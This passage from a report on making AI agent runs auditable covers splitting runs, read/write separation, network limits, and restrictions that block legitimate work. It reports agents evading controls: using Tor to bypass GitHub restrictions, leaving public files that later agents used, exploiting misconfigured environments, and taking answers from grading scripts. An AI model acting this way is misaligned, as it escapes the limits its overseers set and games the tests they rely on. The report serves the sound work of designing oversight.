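Telling an agent to prefer less powerful tools gives an auditor less certainty than removing the more powerful ones. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes a prompt that tells agents to retry, or to try another equally powerful tool, before using a stronger one. An auditor still has to check whether the agent followed the prompt.

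### Splitting runs and separating reading from writing

The firm could also split the office run into two units. The first would look up the tenant's record, query the courier and return only a delivery time. The second would receive that time and Mr Hale's name and do the rest. This would reduce the possible links between steps from 28 to 17, including the handover, because steps 1 and 3 would be in the first unit and the other six in the second.

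The handover matters more than the count. If the handover can hold only a date and two times, the fact about the hospital can't pass through it, and an auditor can see this without reading either unit. If it allows free text, the first unit could pass on the whole sentence.

Agents can also get around such boundaries. In the tests at AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left there. An auditor who reviewed one of those later runs on its own would have missed an important input.

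The smallest possible unit is a single tool call. Wang and Woisetschläger allowed their agents one call per turn and made them wait for the result before acting again. They say this helps make trajectories auditable, but they did not test that claim with reviewers.

Separating read access from write access could shorten some audits considerably. If the office agent can read customer records but not change them, an auditor who finds an altered record can rule out the agent. The firm should enforce this separation through permissions, because a tool's label may be incomplete or wrong. Fan and colleagues' coding software lists every file the agent changes with its editing tools, but not those it changes through the shell.

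Read-only tools can still leak data. Even the courier query sends an order number to another company, and a request for a web page can carry private text in its URL. An auditor checking for leaks therefore has to review calls to these tools too.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Network limits help an auditor most when the agent has a shell, because the possible routes out of the company are otherwise too varied to list. Suppose the boiler firm lets a shell agent connect only to the firm's own systems, the mail server and the courier. The tenant's details could then leave the firm only through the mail server or the courier. If each route has the illustrative 99% chance of a complete log, the chance that both logs are complete is 98%, compared with 37% that all the logs are complete for a hundred routes.

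AISI and Anthropic both tightened network access after their 2026 incidents. AISI is extending the detailed network controls used in its other tests to its cybersecurity tests. Its staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out stricter practices for cybersecurity tests, including those that outside organisations run on its unreleased models. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Each prompt should state which targets, actions and network connections are allowed. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

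These measures are mainly meant to prevent harm, but they could also help auditors. If testers save the results of their network checks, auditors will have a record of internet access, which Anthropic lacked in its first search. Auditors can also check the agent's actions against a written scope. Neither organisation reports measuring whether the changes make later reviews faster or more accurate.

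Auditors should still check the actual connections, because the settings may be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests, it found several cases in which models had made use of misconfigured environments, none of which compromised outside systems.

Attempts to get around a restriction can be easy to detect. AISI's first alert came when an agent used Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, to get around restrictions on GitHub. The office agent's email would not have caused such an alert, because it went through an approved mail server.

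### Blocked work, unforeseen combinations and private data

Restrictions can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In 6 of the 170 failed runs that Barke and colleagues studied, the critical failure was that the agent had no tool for what the user wanted. In another 10, safety policies or access restrictions blocked the agent. Because all 170 runs had failed, these numbers don't show how often such limits interfere with agents in general. Wang and Woisetschläger also argue that an agent with too few actions can't resolve ambiguities in its task.

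An agent that can't finish its task may also look for a way around the limits. Anthropic therefore advises testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explained the rule-breaking, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

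*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that developers should judge restrictions by how often they wrongly block an action, how much they burden users and whether they preserve the evidence for audits, as well as by how many attacks they stop. It adds that the field has no agreed criteria for making these judgments.

A company also cannot foresee every combination of permitted actions. While Mak and colleagues were developing their tests, some agents with a shell took answers from grading scripts in a public code repository. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers for information. The team then blocked the repository and encrypted the files, but those measures stop only the shortcuts it had found.

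Narrow tools have the same problem. Every tool call in the office run was permitted, and the harm came from the combination of calls. The firm could forbid its agent from emailing outsiders after opening a record with health details, but this rule would also have blocked a harmless email telling Mr Hale only the delivery time.

Finally, the records most useful to auditors often contain private data. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem in the Linux part of their study by running their checks on the developers' own machine. Only the verdicts left the machine, with disguised user and session names and no text from the commands. The boiler firm could do the same and tell an outside auditor only whether each email appeared to contain health details. But the auditor could not settle a dispute about a verdict without seeing the email.

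Narrow tools make it easier to hide only part of a record. The firm could restrict access to the body of each email and let more people see the recipient and the time. In a shell log, private text can appear anywhere in a command or its output, so the firm would have to search every entry for it or restrict access to the whole log.
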